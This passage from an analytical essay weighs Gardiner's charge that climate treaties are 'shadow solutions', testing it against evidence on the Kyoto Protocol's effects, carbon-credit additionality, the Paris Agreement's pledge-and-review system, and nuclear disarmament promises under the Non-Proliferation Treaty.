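Casper and colleagues are less fair when they compare their opponents' language with that of the tobacco and oil industries. They note that five of the statement's seventeen signatories had industry ties that it didn't list, although it later carried a general notice about unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The signatories also asked for much of the same information that Casper and colleagues did.

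The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, and Bommasani and colleagues favour transparency but say less clearly what the law should require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, moves partway towards Casper's position. It counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. It also warns that early choices can shape policy for a long time, which is a reason to be careful both in writing a first law and in deciding not to have one.

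The earlier numbers show why reporting rules are a good response to a slow danger but an inadequate one to a fast danger. If a tenth of the harm gets through and the delay teaches nothing, waiting costs 25 and acting now costs 10. If a reporting law that costs 1 would reveal whether the danger is real, waiting costs 7 in total and becomes the best choice. But if three tenths of the harm gets through, waiting costs 17 even with the law, and the government should restrict the danger at once. A government that passed only reporting rules and announced that it had dealt with a fast danger would be offering a shadow solution.

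### Marks of honest doubt

Unreasonable doubt, one of Gardiner's forms of moral corruption, often sounds like ordinary scientific caution, so it is easier to recognize by how doubters behave. Honest doubters can name a result that would change their minds and could arrive before most of the harm, and they stick to that standard. If a minister asks for a study of workers exposed to a chemical, gets a clear result, and then asks for a study of their children, he may have found a real gap, but he should explain why he didn't mention it before.

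People who sincerely want to wait for better evidence support the research and reporting rules that would produce it. This sign is easy to fake. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for a great deal of research while they denied that smoking was dangerous. Opposing both a restriction and any attempt to find out whether it is needed is stronger evidence that someone is using uncertainty as an excuse.

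Honest doubters ask for evidence of safety as well as evidence of danger, which NASA's managers failed to do before the *Challenger* launch. Honest doubters also don't express more doubt in public than in private. Outsiders often can't compare the two until courts or journalists obtain internal documents, as happened with Exxon, and by then decades may have passed.

Outsiders can immediately ask how much harm a delay would allow. A minister who wants two more years of research should be able to estimate that harm roughly and explain why cheap, reversible steps can't start in the meantime. If he has never asked anyone for such an estimate, he has no basis for claiming that waiting is better, even if he is right that the danger is unproven.

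## The Kyoto Protocol: what binding targets achieved

Governments can also stop arguing about the evidence, sign a treaty, and still leave most of a danger to later generations. Gardiner made that charge against the Kyoto Protocol more than a decade before he made it against Paris. Kyoto is a good test of the charge because its targets were numerical and legally binding, and because its main period ended in 2012, so economists have had time to estimate the targets' effect.

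In 1992, developed countries made the first climate promise, a voluntary one to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It soon became clear that most would not, so governments adopted binding targets in Kyoto in December 1997. According to *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015), 37 industrialized countries and the European Union agreed to cut six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

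Each country with a target received a fixed number of allowances, one for each tonne it could emit. If it emitted more, it could buy spare allowances from another country. It could also earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions in another country with a target (joint implementation) or in a developing country (the Clean Development Mechanism, or CDM).

A country that still fell short had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the compliance rules "as good as it gets in international relations". But the penalty would be deducted from a future target that the country had not yet accepted, and once the treaty had been in force for three years, any country could leave with a year's notice. Canada, whose emissions were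 far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and avoided the penalty.

### The bargains of 2001

According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the treaty needed at least 55 ratifications, including from developed countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, the treaty could still take effect only if the other developed countries that stayed out had produced no more than about 9 per cent. Russia, with 17 per cent, could now block the treaty alone, and if Japan, with 8.5 per cent, stayed out, almost every other developed country would have to ratify.

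Both countries bargained hard. At meetings in Bonn in July and Marrakesh in November, the other governments let them count more of the carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets. Russia's limit on these forest credits nearly doubled at Marrakesh. Russia still took three more years to ratify, and in 2003 an adviser to President Putin said that taking part would "doom Russia to poverty, weakness and backwardness". Kyoto came into force in February 2005.

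These concessions show who weakened the treaty, but they are better evidence of rivalry between countries than of buck-passing between generations. Russia and Japan could block the treaty, and they used that power to win better terms from other living people. Even good stewards of their own countries might have done the same.

### A comfortable illusion or a first step

In *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004), Gardiner argued that Kyoto demanded far too little, while Bush and many other critics thought it demanded too much. At best, he thought, it was a "prudent wait-and-see policy" for part of the present generation, which would slow the warming cheaply for people who expected to live another twenty to forty years. At worst it was "a sham" that produced only a "comfortable illusion" of serious progress and would make a real solution harder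 to reach. He briefly considered whether governments saw Kyoto as a necessary first step, and asked why, if so, they were not in more of a hurry.

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre defended the first-step view in the same journal. Her main precedent in *Global Warming* (2004) was international cooperation to protect the ozone layer. She argued that successful cooperation on the climate would begin with measures "so small as to seem inconsequential", but that these would set up the institutions and scientific work from which much larger efforts could grow. Countries had also cooperated on other slow-moving problems, which suggested to her that living people are less selfish than game theorists assume. She advised anyone worried about Kyoto's weakness to start by persuading the United States to join.

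On Gardiner's two verdicts, Kyoto should have produced some cheap emissions cuts if it was a cautious policy for the living, and none if it was a sham. For DeSombre's argument to hold, stronger commitments must also have followed.

### Compliance and hot air

On paper, all 36 countries that took part in the Kyoto Protocol throughout its first commitment period complied with their targets. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen found from the final figures that only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, among them Japan, Spain and Norway, and that all nine bought enough allowances or credits to comply. Japan also remained a party, though it refused a target for the following period. Gardiner's 2026 paper incorrectly lists it with Canada as a country that missed its target and withdrew.

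Together the 36 countries beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but most of that margin came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry. Russia's and Ukraine's targets let them emit as much as they had in 1990. By 1997, emissions across eastern Europe were already far below the targets, and nobody expected them to recover soon. These countries therefore held allowances for emissions they were never going to produce, a surplus that critics called "hot air".

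Suppose one country has allowances for 100 tonnes and emits 65 because its factories have closed, while another has allowances for 40 and emits 45. If the second buys allowances for 5 tonnes from the first, both comply. Together they emit 110 tonnes, the same as they would have without a treaty.

Shishlov and colleagues estimate hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. The rules for counting forests and other land contributed a further 0.4 billion, and the margin would have been about 1 billion smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. They point out that none of these adjustments alone would have caused a collective failure. The last two rows of this table combine them, assuming the amounts can be added.

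| Case | Result against the joint target, in billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| As reported | 2.4 below |
| Without hot air | 0.2 below |
| Without hot air or the land-use rules | 0.2 above |
| The same, with the United States and Canada taking part | 1.2 above |

Hot air explains the size of the surplus better than it explains western countries' behaviour. The nine that exceeded their targets did so by only about 1 per cent of the emissions Kyoto capped, so the treaty's members needed very little of the surplus to comply.

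Full compliance doesn't show that Kyoto changed what the countries did. Compliance depends on how a country's emissions compare with its target, while the treaty's effect is the difference between those emissions and what the country would have emitted without it. A country with a target of 95 that was heading for 90 anyway can comply by doing nothing, while one with the same target that was heading for 120 and cuts to 100 is in breach despite doing far more. The perfect record also leaves out the countries that would have had the most trouble complying. The United States never joined, and Canada, which was going to miss its target, withdrew before its compliance was assessed.

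### Estimating a world without Kyoto

Michael Grubb, an energy policy professor at University College London, compared emissions in 2008–2012 with forecasts made soon after 1997. In both the EU and Japan, emissions were at least 20 per cent lower than the central projections. Kyoto does not explain all of that difference, because the forecasters did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis, which closed factories and lowered emissions regardless of the treaty.

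A better method is to compare countries that took on targets with countries that didn't. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) examines how emissions changed in 40 countries between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. Countries whose emissions were already falling may have been more willing to accept a target, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To address this problem, the paper uses membership of the International Criminal Court. Countries that joined the court were also more likely to take on Kyoto targets, but joining shouldn't itself affect emissions. Differences in emissions that correlate with court membership are therefore more likely to come from Kyoto.

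By this method, Kyoto cut domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. But it did not reduce the countries' carbon footprints, which are the emissions from making everything they consume, including imports. Countries with targets had started importing more of the goods whose production emits carbon, which economists call carbon leakage. If leakage was as large as these figures imply, Kyoto did not reduce global emissions.

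The leakage result is less certain than it looks. China joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have boomed anyway. In an article for VoxEU, an economics site, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated domestic emissions savings of 0 to 9 per cent, depending on the model. With the median estimate, extra imports cancelled about 40 per cent of the savings rather than all of them. Their main study also stops in 2007, a year before the targets applied.

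Almer and Winkler think the 7 per cent is spurious. Emissions were roughly flat in rich countries and rising quickly in poorer ones well before Kyoto, so simply comparing the two groups would attribute to the treaty a gap that was already opening. They instead compared each of 15 western countries with a weighted mix of places without targets whose emissions had matched that country's before it ratified. In one version the mix consisted of US states, which are rich and had no obligations under Kyoto. None of the 15 countries showed a lasting reduction compared with its mix, and several emitted more. The method did detect the fall in Poland's emissions after the Soviet collapse.

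But the study could easily have missed a small effect. Almer and Winkler counted a difference as significant only if it stood out more than the differences for all 19 untreated places that they tested in the same way. Canada's emissions rose as much as 13 per cent above those of its American twin without passing this test, so a real cut of 7 per cent might not have passed either. The strict test doesn't explain why so many countries emitted more than their twins, which counts against the view that Kyoto worked.

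*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) estimates that emissions were about 7 per cent below the level expected without Kyoto. It uses a version of the synthetic method that measures the effect across all the ratifying industrialized countries together, which makes a modest effect easier to detect. The newest estimate, from *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026), is about 9 per cent. It is little evidence of what binding targets achieved, because the study treats ratification as the same in every country, and some countries that ratified, such as Fiji and Afghanistan, had no target to meet.

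Some support for Kyoto comes from research on a single policy, the carbon market that the EU set up largely to meet its Kyoto target. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that the market saved about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of emissions and almost half of what EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Kyoto therefore seems more likely to have cut its members' own emissions by a few per cent than not at all, though leakage reduced the benefit to the climate. World emissions from fuel, meanwhile, rose by about a third between 1995 and 2007.

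"Sham" is therefore probably too strong, and Gardiner's milder verdict fits better. Grubb puts the cost of compliance at less than 0.1 per cent of the EU's GDP, which sounds like the cheap insurance Gardiner described, but many experts had expected four to ten times as much. European governments signed up to what looked like a larger sacrifice than they ended up making, which counts a little in their favour.

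### Credits for cuts that were coming anyway

Under the CDM, a wind farm in India could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it kept out of the air. A European power company could then buy the credit and emit a tonne more. World emissions stayed the same if the wind farm depended on the credits, but rose by a tonne if the developer would have built it anyway, and the buyer's country could count the credit toward its target either way.

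Projects therefore had to be "additional", meaning they would not have gone ahead without the credits. Developers typically had to show that the expected return was too low without the credits and high enough with them. They supplied the figures themselves, and outsiders could rarely check them.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested these claims without relying on anyone's accounts. They collected data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits, and looked for pairs built in the same state and year. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi in Gujarat received credits. Ten miles away, another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without them, on a less windy site three miles farther from a substation. If the worse site was worth building on without a subsidy, the better one almost certainly was too.

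They found such a comparison for 257 of the 476 farms, which accounted for 52 per cent of the credits. This is a minimum, because a farm with no obviously worse neighbour could also have been profitable without the credits. A lottery would have wasted fewer credits. The remaining farms could have made up for the waste only if each of their credits had represented 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

Calel and colleagues also extrapolate their result to the whole CDM, estimating 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions. This estimate is much less certain because it depends on Chinese dams and Brazilian projects having been as wasteful as Indian wind farms. Some industrial projects were certainly worse. Refrigerant factories in China and Russia increased production to generate more HFC-23, a by-product and powerful greenhouse gas, because the credits for destroying it were worth more than the refrigerant.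 Regulators eventually banned those credits.

CDM credits came to only about 0.3 billion tonnes a year in Kyoto's first period, so the countries would have met their joint target even if none of the credits had represented real emissions cuts. The credits matter more as a precedent.

### What Kyoto left behind

In 2012 governments agreed in Doha on a second round of targets, averaging 18 per cent below 1990 levels for 2013–2020. This was the much tougher goal DeSombre would have hoped for, but Japan and Russia did not take part and the United States was still outside. Nguyen and colleagues find no clear effect on emissions. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then governments had turned to the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets. DeSombre can answer that her advice about the United States was not followed,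 but a first step that depends on the largest emitter joining later is risky.

Her argument about institutions has held up better. Kyoto gave countries common rules for counting emissions and a reason to build carbon markets, and Europe's market has outlasted the targets it was meant to help meet. In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun calls the treaty "an important step in the right direction" but accepts that its targets were not ambitious enough.

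Some of Kyoto's weak parts have lasted too. At the 2025 climate talks, governments agreed to close the CDM, and a UNFCCC (2025) text gives its board until 31 December 2026 to stop accrediting the auditors who check projects. But projects that had already applied could move to the new crediting system under Paris if their host governments approved by June 2026. Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* estimated that roughly 980 million credits might cross over. Researchers writing for VoxDev, a development economics site, warn that the Paris system and new markets in China and India allow trading under rules much like the CDM's, and so could end up paying for the same kind of wind farm.

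## The Paris Agreement: progress or the appearance of it

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a strong successor to Kyoto and settled for voluntary national pledges. In Paris in December 2015, they turned those pledges into a permanent system. François Hollande, the French president, told delegates that they could stand proudly before their children and grandchildren. Gardiner points out that ministers had said nearly the same about Kyoto. He thinks Paris shares many of Kyoto's faults and in some ways makes matters worse.

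### How the agreement works

In Paris, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also aimed to reach net zero in the second half of the century, meaning that people would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit. The agreement doesn't divide these collective goals into national shares. Instead, each government writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Each plan is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the government decides what that means.

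Every five years, beginning in 2023, governments also hold a global stocktake of their collective progress, which does not grade individual countries. A committee of experts helps countries carry out the agreement, but its work must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Countries have to submit plans and report on them, but they face no penalty for missing a target or for choosing an easy one. This arrangement is known as pledge and review.

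### Gardiner's four criteria

Gardiner now groups his 2004 demands for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol under ambition, universality, compliance and fairness. He gives both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of the Paris Agreement on each.

Optimists can point out that the agreement's temperature goals are stricter than anything in Kyoto, and that requiring countries to improve their plans every five years resembles a cap that tightens over time. Shortly before the summit, analysts expected warming of 4–5°C by 2100 under business as usual, and 2.6–3.6°C if countries kept their first pledges, which would still have missed even the 2°C goal. Negotiators had also weakened the text. "Commitments" to cut emissions became "contributions", and very late in the talks the United States got "shall" changed to "should" in the clause on rich countries' targets. One African negotiator said "nobody's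 buying" the French hosts' explanation that "shall" had been a typographical error.

Gardiner sees the influence of moral corruption in these changes, but "should" has a more ordinary explanation. A legal duty to cut emissions would probably have needed the consent of the US Senate, which was very unlikely to give it. The American negotiators can therefore say that they accepted the weaker word so that their country could join the agreement, but the senators can't use that excuse, because their opposition was the obstacle.

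John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, had also wanted the 1.5°C limit in the agreement as an aspiration rather than a target. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, rejected that reading in an advisory opinion in July 2025. The judges unanimously found that 1.5°C had become the primary temperature goal and that governments have limited freedom in setting their climate plans. Each government must exercise stringent due diligence, and the plans must together be capable of meeting the goal. The judges also said that countries outside the agreement still have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. Nobody can enforce an advisory opinion directly, but campaigners can cite it in national courts, and governments will find it harder to argue that a weak target is a purely domestic matter.

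The Paris Agreement's strongest point is its universality. Kyoto's targets covered about 30 per cent of world emissions, while the plans for Paris covered more than 90 per cent. Gardiner is less impressed, because nearly every country had ratified the earlier agreements too, and rich and poor countries still set different kinds of target. China, which produced 28 per cent of emissions in 2014, promised only that its emissions would peak by 2030. India promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by about a third from the 2005 level. Even that promise was conditional on foreign aid, and India estimated that its climate plans would require at least $2.5 trillion by 2030.

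This criticism is hard to reconcile with Gardiner's demand for fairness. The average Indian used energy equivalent to 0.6 tonnes of oil in 2011, about a third of the world average, so a fair agreement would surely let India's energy use grow. Gardiner accepts that developing countries' first pledges looked reasonable given their wealth and past emissions, and that rich countries' pledges fell far short. An agreement could probably satisfy both criteria only if rich countries paid for much of the cleaner energy that poorer ones need.

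Rich countries have been slow to pay. In 2009 they promised $100 billion a year by 2020, but they did not reach that sum until 2022, when loans made up about 70 per cent of the funding. By 2023 the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the international funds, had committed $12.8 billion but paid out only $3.6 billion. At the 2024 talks in Baku, governments agreed to raise the yearly sum to $300 billion by 2035, although developing countries and an independent expert group had called for about $1.3 trillion. Optimists can reply that the total is rising, that the most vulnerable countries themselves demanded the 1.5°C goal, and that governments set up a fund for climate damage in 2022 after years of American resistance. The agreement has made climate policy somewhat fairer, but far less so than its language about equity suggests.

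Compliance is the weakest part of the agreement. It is hard to say which countries are falling behind, because the stocktake covers only collective progress, the expert committee must be non-adversarial, and countries measure their targets from different starting years. This weakens the optimists' argument that publishing the plans lets voters and rival governments shame the laggards. Optimists also argue that countries need no punishment if they promise only what they are willing to do. The political scientist Robert Keohane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer explained that almost every country signed because joining required little and looked good, while staying out would have been embarrassing. Meeting or raising a target costs money, so concern for reputation may not be enough to make countries do it.

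Little prevents a country from leaving the agreement. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, and President Biden brought it back in 2021. Trump took it out again in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Other governments had accepted weaker terms largely to keep the United States in, but it left anyway. Gardiner fears that the rest of the agreement could unravel as a result. The effect on emissions may be smaller than that suggests. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, an article on the UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment, lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the American policy reversals in the coming years.

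### What "on track" leaves out

Nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, so analysts who quote a single temperature must choose a probability of staying below it. Just before the Paris summit, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses national climate policies, calculated that the first pledges gave a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 2.7°C and a 66 per cent chance of limiting it to 3.0°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) usually quotes the temperature that has a 66 per cent chance of not being exceeded, which leaves a one-in-three chance of more warming.

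In 2025 UNEP added a 90 per cent figure to its main chart. The table combines the temperatures in the summary of *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) with the 90 per cent figures that Gardiner takes from the full report.

| What governments do | 66 per cent chance of staying below | 90 per cent chance of staying below |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Carry out the plans they made without conditions | 2.5°C | 2.9°C |
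| Also carry out the plans that depend on outside help | 2.3°C | 2.8°C |

Including every net-zero pledge lowers the 90 per cent figure to 2.3°C, which is still above the limit. Gardiner calls it "shamefully irresponsible" to offer future generations a 50 per cent chance of avoiding dangerous warming, and he doesn't think a two-in-three chance is much better. He welcomes UNEP's change and wants to see a 95 per cent figure as well.

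He is right that somebody should have to defend the choice. Neither the modellers nor the governments that use their models have had to say what chance of failure is acceptable, as they would for a bridge. It is less clear that moral corruption explains their silence. The IPCC uses "likely" for anything with at least a 66 per cent probability, and analysts may simply have taken this convention for describing confidence and used it as a standard of safety. People alive today benefit from the looser standard either way, so they have a reason to check it.

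Gardiner also objects that many of the scenarios that meet the Paris goals rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Soon after the summit, the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters warned that the main method, burning plants for energy and burying the carbon, was still highly speculative. Gardiner adds that charts that start from "current policies" make those policies look like the worst case, even though a government can repeal them, as the United States has been doing.

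### Emissions in 2025 and the plans for 2035

UNEP's latest assessment, published in October 2026, puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). This was about 0.16 billion tonnes less than in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions fell. UNEP's report a year earlier had put the 2024 total at 57.7 billion tonnes, so the apparent rise between the two reports comes from revised data.

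Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports projections of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, unchanged from the previous report, and 2.6°C under national plans. The projection for national plans was 2.3–2.5°C in 2025, when UNEP warned that the American withdrawal alone would add 0.1°C.

UNEP also concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without first exceeding it for decades. In the best path it still considers possible, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and then decline. Emissions would have to fall 18 per cent below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If governments carry out their plans in full, emissions will fall by only 5–8 per cent by 2030 and 11–15 per cent by 2035. Every further five years of emissions at the present level adds about 0.1°C to the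 peak, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*.

Even this best path has only about a 50 per cent chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, so the even odds that Gardiner objects to are now part of the official benchmark. The new benchmark also makes the shortfall look smaller. UNEP's summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, puts the gap between the plans and the new path at 16 billion tonnes in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes against the benchmark UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. UNEP gives both numbers, and the older path is no longer possible. But readers who see only the headline figure could think that governments had closed a third of the gap, when most of the change came from giving up on the harder goal.

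In November, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) put warming under current policies at 2.7°C, slightly higher than its previous estimate, and concluded that collective action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its estimate of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C, even though they had just finished a round of new plans, the process by which the Paris Agreement was supposed to raise ambition.

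### The case for Paris

UNEP has documented this shortfall for years but denies that Paris has failed. In 2025 it said it was "indisputable" that the agreement had been a pivotal driving force for climate action, citing lower projections of future emissions, progress on net-zero pledges, advances in governance and accountability, and the faster spread of renewable energy.

Politicians and analysts most often defend the Paris Agreement by pointing to lower projections of warming. Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Emissions have also grown more slowly, by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, the world would have emitted roughly 5 billion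 tonnes more in 2025.

Solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasters expected, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. UNEP also reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Net-zero pledges cover about 70 per cent of the world's emissions, and some governments, including Britain and the EU, have written theirs into law. But it is hard to judge how credible such distant targets are.

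Defenders add that critics underestimate how hard the job is. Anne Olhoff, who helps lead the UNEP reports, calls it "a monstrous task" and thinks it naive to expect the whole world economy to change overnight. But she also says, in *Five Facts You Need To Know* (Shah, 2026), that people spent decades postponing cuts and now face the consequences, though the world can still meet the Paris goals.

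The philosopher Dale Jamieson defends the agreement differently. He thinks it always depended on mass movements pushing governments to act, so if it has disappointed, the public is to blame rather than the agreement. Gardiner answers that he doesn't remember anyone telling the public this in 2015. His reply is fair, since the leaders' speeches gave people much more reason to relax than to organize.

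### How much of the improvement Paris caused

Most of these improvements could have happened without Paris. The price of solar panels was falling long before 2015, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories. In 2014, a year before the summit, China had already announced its plan for peak emissions, and Gardiner suspects that many countries pledged what they already expected to do. A change of method also explains some of the apparent improvement. Projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in UNEP's 2024 report to 2.8°C in the next one, but a third of that drop came from the new method.

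Gardiner also cites UNEP's finding that emissions in 2019 were about what it had projected ten years earlier for a world with no new climate policies, which UNEP called a "lost decade". The finding is good evidence against the UN climate process as a whole but weak evidence against Paris, because more than half of that decade had passed before the summit and most of the first national plans applied to the years after 2020.

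The timing of the projections is ambiguous too. In the 2023 stocktake, the UN climate secretariat credited international cooperation with a steady fall in projected warming:

| Year | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.7–4.8°C |
| 2015 | 3.0–3.2°C |
| 2021 | 2.6–2.7°C |
| 2022 | 2.4–2.6°C |

The largest fall came before governments adopted the agreement, so a sceptic can conclude that Paris didn't cause it. But governments had already submitted their first pledges, and many wrote them because the summit was coming, so a defender can count the fall as an early effect of Paris.

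Economists could estimate Kyoto's effect by comparing countries that had targets with countries that didn't. Almost every country joined Paris, which is the agreement's greatest success but leaves no good comparison group, so its effect is very hard to measure. The agreement probably did some good, if only because it gave nearly every government a deadline for writing a climate plan and gave citizens something to hold their government to. But nobody can say with any confidence how many of the 5 billion tonnes are due to Paris, and UNEP goes well beyond the evidence when it calls the agreement's role indisputable.

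### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Researchers running an experiment don't have to find a comparison group, because they decide who faces a review. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) report such an experiment in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*. Players in small groups could give up some of their own money to help the whole group, much as countries can cut emissions at their own expense. They set a group target, made individual pledges and then chose how much to contribute. Players reviewed one another's behaviour in only some of the groups.

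Review changed targets and pledges more than it changed players' contributions. Gardiner would expect this pattern. Players who knew that others would judge them wanted to look more generous, and a pledge was an easy way to do so.

The experiment left out features that might make review work better between countries. A government's pledge can become national law, and a company that has built a wind turbine factory will lobby to keep the policy that supports it. The players had no voters or courts to answer to. They could, however, see exactly what everyone had contributed, which governments usually can't do under Paris. The result gives reason to doubt that review alone will raise contributions, but it can't show how much Paris has achieved with the help of courts, voters and cheap solar panels.

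### Replacing Paris or working around it

Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention to replace or transform the Paris Agreement. The convention would design institutions to protect future generations from climate change and other dangers that the living can pass on. He thinks the most important work would then happen outside the UN talks.

Bourban (2026), in *Climate Policy after Paris*, accepts Gardiner's diagnosis but thinks the convention Gardiner proposes would take too long, since a few more years of emissions at the current level would commit the world to 1.5°C of warming. Bourban used to favour reforming the agreement, and had proposed a calculator to score how fair each country's plan was, but he gave up on reform when countries revised their first plans and barely improved them. He would rather concentrate on national governments and cities. For example, a government could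 end fossil fuel subsidies, put a price on carbon, spend the proceeds on renewable energy and compensate poor households.

Gardiner replies that cities, companies and universities have been trying this for decades without coming close to the cuts that are needed. He also notes that the US Constitutional Convention took only a few months. That comparison is weak because the 13 American states were neighbours that already shared a congress, while Gardiner would need the cooperation of nearly 200 countries, including the ones that wouldn't accept the word "shall". His stronger answer is that officials can put a price on carbon while other people plan a convention. Bourban is probably right about speed, though, since a government can begin his programme this year.

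Hourdequin worries about how Gardiner's account of the moral storm affects people who believe it. Some of her students found it convincing and concluded that ethics was hopeless, so climate policy would have to rely on self-interest. Taken to its logical conclusion, this could mean that poor countries in danger from rising seas would pay rich ones to stop polluting. Gardiner finds the students' conclusion perplexing because he had argued against Weisbach that a policy limited by short-term self-interest would miss the climate goals.

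A few students at one college can't show that pessimism generally has this effect, but Hourdequin also describes habits that are easy to recognize. Lecturers explain how bad things are and then tell the young that their generation will fix it. Other people who care about the climate insist that no alternative is possible, or train students to fit into the institutions that cause the problem. She thinks such people are torn between a comfortable way of life and the need to change it, and should face this openly. Gardiner largely agrees but warns that too much soul-searching could itself distract from changing laws and industries.

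### How far the label fits

A shadow solution differs from hypocrisy in that the danger would remain even if everyone kept their word. This test gives different results for different parts of the Paris Agreement. If governments met every target for 2030 and 2035 and did nothing more, warming would still reach about 2.6°C, so those targets are much too weak. If governments also kept all their net-zero promises, Climate Action Tracker expects about 1.9°C, which would still miss 1.5°C but would avoid much of the harm. Those promises come much closer to an adequate response, so governments that break them will be guilty of hypocrisy.

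The public presentation was also mixed. Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary general, called the agreement a "monumental success", and President Obama said leaders had "met the moment". But Obama admitted that it was imperfect, and in the accompanying decision governments noted "with concern" that their pledges fell short of a 2°C path. UNEP has publicized the shortfall every year since. People who listened only to the speeches would have got a false impression, but governments did not hide the facts.

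The hardest claim to support is that the interests of the powerful explain the agreement's weak design. The change from "shall" to "should" is good evidence that American politics weakened one clause, and rich countries' resistance to paying for climate damage is evidence that their interests shaped another. Neither shows that governments were protecting the living at the expense of later generations. Rivalry between countries would have produced much the same text, as it did with Kyoto.

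Paris therefore rates high on universality, middling on ambition and low on fairness, and it fails on compliance. Its near-term national targets work much like a shadow solution, whatever governments intended, but its long-term goals do not. Gardiner's milder description, a moderate but deeply compromised effort that favours the people now alive, fits this record better than his harsher one, a dangerous illusion that obstructs real action. To establish the harsher charge, he would have to show that governments would have done more without Paris. That is hard to do without a comparison group, and UNEP's defence is weakened by the same problem.

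## Nuclear disarmament promises and what followed them

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so nobody can compare its members with countries that stayed out. Nuclear weapons allow a different comparison, because the same governments have made two kinds of promise about them. For more than fifty years they have promised to negotiate disarmament, without setting a date. They have also signed treaties with exact limits, deadlines and inspectors.

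### What Article VI requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. It recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire one. Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union left such an article out of their 1967 drafts, then added one under pressure from other countries, in looser terms than Mexico had proposed.

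In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice considered whether international law ever permits countries to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' summary of the case, the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that using them would generally be illegal, with no firm conclusion for a country whose survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that countries must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion, though the General Assembly hadn't asked about this.

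That meant states had to achieve disarmament as well as discuss it. But the opinion isn't binding, and this part of it is hard to apply to individual governments because no country can conclude a negotiation alone.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining tool, the threat to let it lapse. In exchange they got a set of disarmament principles and a stronger system of review conferences, normally held every five years.

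### Thirteen steps and 64 actions

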